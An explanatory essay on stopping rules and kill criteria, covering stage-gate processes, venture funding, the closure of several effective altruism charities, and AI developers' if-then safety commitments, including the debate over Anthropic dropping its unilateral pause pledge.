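Many companies build stopping points into product development with a *stage-gate* process. A project moves through stages such as a business case, development, testing and launch. At a gate before each stage, senior managers compare the results so far with criteria set in advance. They can fund the next stage, end the project, put it on hold or send it back for more work. In principle, this combines an imposed rule with a decision maker from outside the team, the two aids that worked best for the executives in Boulding and colleagues' study.

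Gates don't always stop bad projects. Klingebiel and Esser (2020) found that projects at the phone maker Sony Ericsson escalated through its gates. The managers at a gate have often approved the same project at earlier ones, so by the third or fourth they are no longer outsiders. Liang cites a 2014 study by Sarangee and colleagues in which no team reported using stopping rules against escalation.

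Venture capitalists have a stronger version of the same tool. They fund a start-up in rounds, so stopping is the default. Unless investors agree to another round, the company may run out of money. But Isin Guler (2007) found that venture capital firms became less likely to pull out of a company as the rounds went by, even though the prospects of a good return were falling. She put much of this down to pressure from other investors and politics inside the firms, where a partner who has repeatedly defended a company doesn't want to write it off.

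Gates can also end good projects. *Get Fat Fast* (van Oorschot and colleagues, 2010) models projects, such as software development, in which managers tend to underestimate the work and overestimate how quickly they can put a team together. Stage-gate encourages low spending at the start, when the project is most uncertain. The small team falls behind, some of its members leave under the pressure, and the project misses its first gate. Management concludes that the project isn't viable, when the missed gate is only evidence that the starting budget was too small. A slightly larger one might have saved the project.

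### When stopping rules go wrong

A rule with a vague state, such as "if customers don't like it", lets the team decide later what it meant, so Duke prefers numbers that others can check. Liang's experiments suggest that the team should also write down how it will treat a near miss, for example that 39 customers counts as a miss. Liang recommends turning people's attention back to the ultimate goal. For the start-up, that means asking whether 39 customers make a profitable business likely, instead of how easily it could find one more.

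Dates are easy to move when the only people who know about them want more time. *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal* (Lee, Keil and Kasi, 2012) cites earlier research suggesting that publicly announcing a limit on resources makes people less willing to escalate their commitment. A firmer remedy is to let funding end on the date unless someone outside the team approves more. Guler's results suggest that this shouldn't be the person who approved the previous funding.

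Teams can also game the measure. The start-up from the earlier example could reach 40 customers by giving the product away. If heavy discounts raised an unviable project's chance of reaching the mark from 10% to 50%, 59 out of 100 projects would pass instead of 31, and the total gain would fall from $8.9 million to $6.1 million. Counting only customers who pay full price would help, as would having someone outside the team do the counting.

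False stops are the hardest failure to fix because companies rarely find out about them. When a company does, its next decision may also suffer. In two experiments with 302 innovation managers in total, Nickel and colleagues found that managers who had ended a promising project too soon expected more regret about dropping the next one. Among managers who focused most on potential gains, this expected regret led to more escalation of commitment.

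One remedy is to review a project after it misses a target instead of ending it automatically, but the review needs some preparation. Pala and colleagues gave business students bad news about a supermarket strategy they had backed and asked how much of €1 million they would now invest. Students with no help invested about €624,000 on average, while those who received a diagram of how the important factors affected one another invested about €433,000. Those who received a plain list of the factors invested about €489,000, but that reduction was only marginally significant.

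A review is worth holding only if reviewers can tell good projects from bad ones. Suppose they approve 4 of the 6 viable start-up projects that miss the 40-customer mark. Finishing those 4 brings in $1.6 million after costs, but each unviable project they approve loses $100,000. The company would be better off with an automatic stop if reviewers approved more than 16 of the 63 unviable projects.

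## Use in effective altruism projects and AI company safety policies

A charity arguably needs a stopping rule more than a company does. A company without customers runs out of money, but a charity can continue for as long as it appeals to donors, whether or not it helps anyone. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good with limited money and time. Several charities connected with it have closed and publicly explained why, though none of the three closures described below was automatic.

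### Three charities that closed

No Lean Season came closest to having a kill criterion. The programme lent farm workers in Bangladesh about $20 for a bus ticket to a city, where they could find work in the hungry months before harvest. In 2014 the offer raised the share who made the trip from 34% to 77%. In NPR's *Why This Charity Isn't Afraid To Say It Failed* (2019), Karen Levy of Evidence Action, which ran the programme, describes the charity's promise to test its programmes at every stage and shut down any that have no impact.

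In 2017 Evidence Action expanded the programme to about 160,000 households, but the loans didn't lead anyone to travel who wasn't already going to. Evidence Action didn't shut the programme down. Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak, the Yale economist who had devised it, suspected that the local partner had set its loan officers' targets too low because the partner had expected to find only 100,000 eligible people. Officers who stopped at their targets would have served the keenest people first, and those people would have travelled even without a loan.

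Evidence Action therefore ran one more round and announced a narrower condition: it would seek no new funding if it couldn't confirm the problem and fix it. It never got a clear answer. According to Evidence Action's *exited programs*, a problem with the partner forced it to end that relationship in 2018. It then considered the cost of rebuilding, its other opportunities and the poor 2017 results, and closed the programme. Evidence Action had set a condition in advance, but it based its decision on this later review.

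The Maternal Health Initiative, a charity that came out of the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship (now AIM), trained health workers in Ghana to advise new mothers on contraception. In *Sarah Eustis-Guthrie on why she shut down her charity* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), its co-founder says that within months of starting, the founders had so many doubts that they considered stopping. They agreed to run a programme and return to the doubts in a year. They aimed to raise contraceptive use by about 10 percentage points in their pilot.

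The number didn't settle whether the charity should continue. One version of the programme had no effect on contraceptive use. The other appeared to raise it by 3 points when the charity surveyed women at their appointments, and by 22 points in a phone survey two weeks later that reached only 41 women. The founders then did more research and found that many new mothers were at little risk of pregnancy because they were breastfeeding and abstaining from sex. They concluded that even a 10-point rise would fall well short of justifying the money, and closed the charity. A rule to continue after a 10-point rise could have kept a weak project going.

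The Center for Effective Aid Policy, from the same incubator, lobbied governments to spend foreign aid more cost-effectively. It started with $160,000 in 2022 and closed in May 2024. In *Center for Effective Aid Policy has shut down*, the charity's director describes a gradual loss of conviction and mentions no stopping condition set in advance. The charity had many countable achievements, including meetings in three countries' parliaments in one month, an event with almost 300 guests, and the adoption of one of its aims in two Dutch parties' election programmes. But plans made with decision makers kept fizzling out.

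Most of the meetings were what Astro Teller calls pedestals, the easy parts of a project. A criterion such as "a ministry has agreed to a pilot by month 15" would have tested the hard part, but it might also have led the charity to quit when it should have continued. The director admits that the charity may have folded too quickly, and its political adviser in the Netherlands thought that more time and better work could have got cost-effectiveness into the coalition agreement.

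### Does the movement celebrate quitting too much?

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum gave the aid charity's post announcing its closure 538 karma, the site's measure of approval. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, published anonymously, expresses concern about this enthusiasm. A project with a 20% chance of transforming its field can be well worth funding, but it will usually look like a failure in its early years. In aid policy, building relationships and expertise may take longer than a new charity's first grant lasts.

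Joey Savoie of AIM replied that founders still keep weak projects going too often. If six charities started together, he would expect the most good to come from closing the bottom two after two years and moving their staff and money to the top two. Closing about a third of charities would be roughly double AIM's actual rate. The anonymous author agreed about moving the money but had doubts about moving the staff, since jobs at successful charities attract strong applicants anyway.

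Savoie's argument about money is the stronger one, because even a promising long shot is a poor use of a grant that would do more elsewhere. But his one-third is only an estimate, and nobody can observe what the closed charities would have achieved. His rule is also hard to use as a kill criterion because it compares charities with one another, so founders can't tell from their own results whether they have met it. The incubator can tell, and its identity is less tied to any one of the six.

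Organisations outside effective altruism seem much more reluctant to close. One governance consultant recalls advising about a dozen organisations to shut down or drop a programme, and can think of only one that took the advice seriously.

### Exit conditions for a career move

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Eustis-Guthrie for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a similar method for her own speculative projects. She estimates the odds, sets a period such as three months, and decides at the end whether to continue, counting either answer as a success. Eustis-Guthrie recommends "reevaluation points" like these for people as well as organisations. She tells Rodriguez and Harris that one benefit is being able to write down a doubt and stop worrying about it until the date arrives.

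This advice is for projects and careers in general, and it gives a date without a state. Someone leaving a job to move into AI safety could add a state, such as "if I have no paid offer in the field by next December, I'll go back to my old profession." It is best to write this before resigning, while going back still seems reasonable and not like a defeat.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have adopted a related tool called the *if-then commitment*, a promise to have certain safeguards ready if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model or developing it further. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank.

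Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise an amateur on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If the model would give this person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, say over 10%, the developer may release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such help from it. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

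| | Kill criterion in Duke's form | If-then commitment |
|---|---|---|
| State | A target missed | A capability reached |
| Date | Fixed in advance | Usually none |
| Result | The team quits | The developer waits until safeguards exist |
| If rivals carry on | Makes no difference | May release the developer from the commitment |
| Who judges | Ideally someone outside the team | Often the developer |

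A start-up wants to reach its target, and an AI developer also wants its model to reach the capability named in its safety policy, because better models sell. But reaching that capability brings an obligation under the policy, so the developer has a reason to decide that its model hasn't quite reached it yet.

A kill criterion without a date makes it easier to keep going. A start-up that has set a target for the end of month three must stop if it has nothing to show by then. A developer with unclear test results can continue, unless its policy treats doubt as a trigger, because it hasn't definitely reached the capability named in the policy. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory when tests show that the capability is getting close. He also sees an advantage in having no date, since people who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect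 them can support the same commitment.

In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky also suggests an "escape clause" that would free a developer from its commitments if a rival without similar ones were close to building more capable models. A cautious AI company that stopped might leave development to careless competitors, a danger that doesn't arise when a founder closes a start-up. Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and thought regulation would eventually have to replace such commitments.

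The early policies varied in strictness. In 2024, OpenAI's framework barred the release of any model whose risk was still above "medium" after safeguards, and further development of any model still above "high". Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set capability levels but left the company to choose safeguards case by case. It also allowed for pausing development.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

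The best-known example is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in September 2023. It set stricter safeguards for each higher level of model capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

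In its announcement of the 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on its third level of safeguards in May 2025 without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold, so in this case doubt was enough to trigger them.

But the company also adjusted its rules. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In the month it switched on the third level, it also amended the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, a change it called minor. Both decisions may have been sensible, but rules that a company sets for itself tend to loosen in this way.

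On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. On 24 February it replaced its safety policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were out before they finished. Second, politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for later levels. The think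 tank RAND considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic makes the clearest case about competitors in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

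Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public but not hard commitments, and has promised to report regularly on its models' risks. It has also adopted some commitments that apply only when it is confident that competitors are doing the same. Later revisions have been smaller. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

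### Was it a broken promise?

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He argues that the old policy made honest risk assessment harder. Announcing that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have badly hurt the company and, he thinks, done little good for the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the capability or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

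He also argues that a commitment made in ignorance can tie a company to the wrong action. He expects that a lone pause in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He thinks the policy achieved most when its goals were ambitious but achievable, as with the filters, and that impossible goals distorted the company's priorities. He still thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts anyone can specify them well enough in advance.

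Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. One says employees told them on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Others say people chose jobs partly because of the commitment to pause. They argue that Anthropic should have said so plainly if the commitment had always depended on what competitors did, and that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can rewrite a rule whenever it disagrees with the result. Some also point to the money Anthropic's leaders stand to make, and to Karnofsky's stake through his marriage to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

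Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that. But he points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when competitors didn't follow similar rules. He has also seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

The critics seem right about the promise. Policies normally can be amended, but people reasonably expected Anthropic to use that right to improve the thresholds and safeguards, not to remove the consequence of crossing a threshold. Karnofsky may still be right that pausing alone would do little good. His point about distorted assessments applies to kill criteria generally, since any rule with a painful consequence gives people a reason to deny that they have met its conditions. One solution is to remove the consequence, and another is to have somebody else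 decide whether the company has crossed the threshold.

### Would outside enforcement help?

A law that applied to every developer would weaken the argument about competitors. It could also take the judgement away from the company with the most to lose. This resembles the experiment in which executives stopped more failing products under a predetermined rule than under one they had set themselves. But the executives were individuals deciding about an imaginary product, so the result doesn't show how a regulator would handle a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

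Enforcement alone wouldn't make the thresholds clearer, because a regulator would have the same inconclusive tests. But a regulator could decide who has to prove what. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic proposes requiring developers of sufficiently capable models to make a strong case for safety, and having third parties judge whether the case is good enough. Unclear evidence would then count against the developer, much as a lack of orders counts against a start-up when its deadline arrives.

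In a February 2026 announcement, Anthropic said that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act had begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It also said that discussions of safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States. Even a federal law would not bind developers in other countries, so Anthropic wants governments to harmonise their standards.
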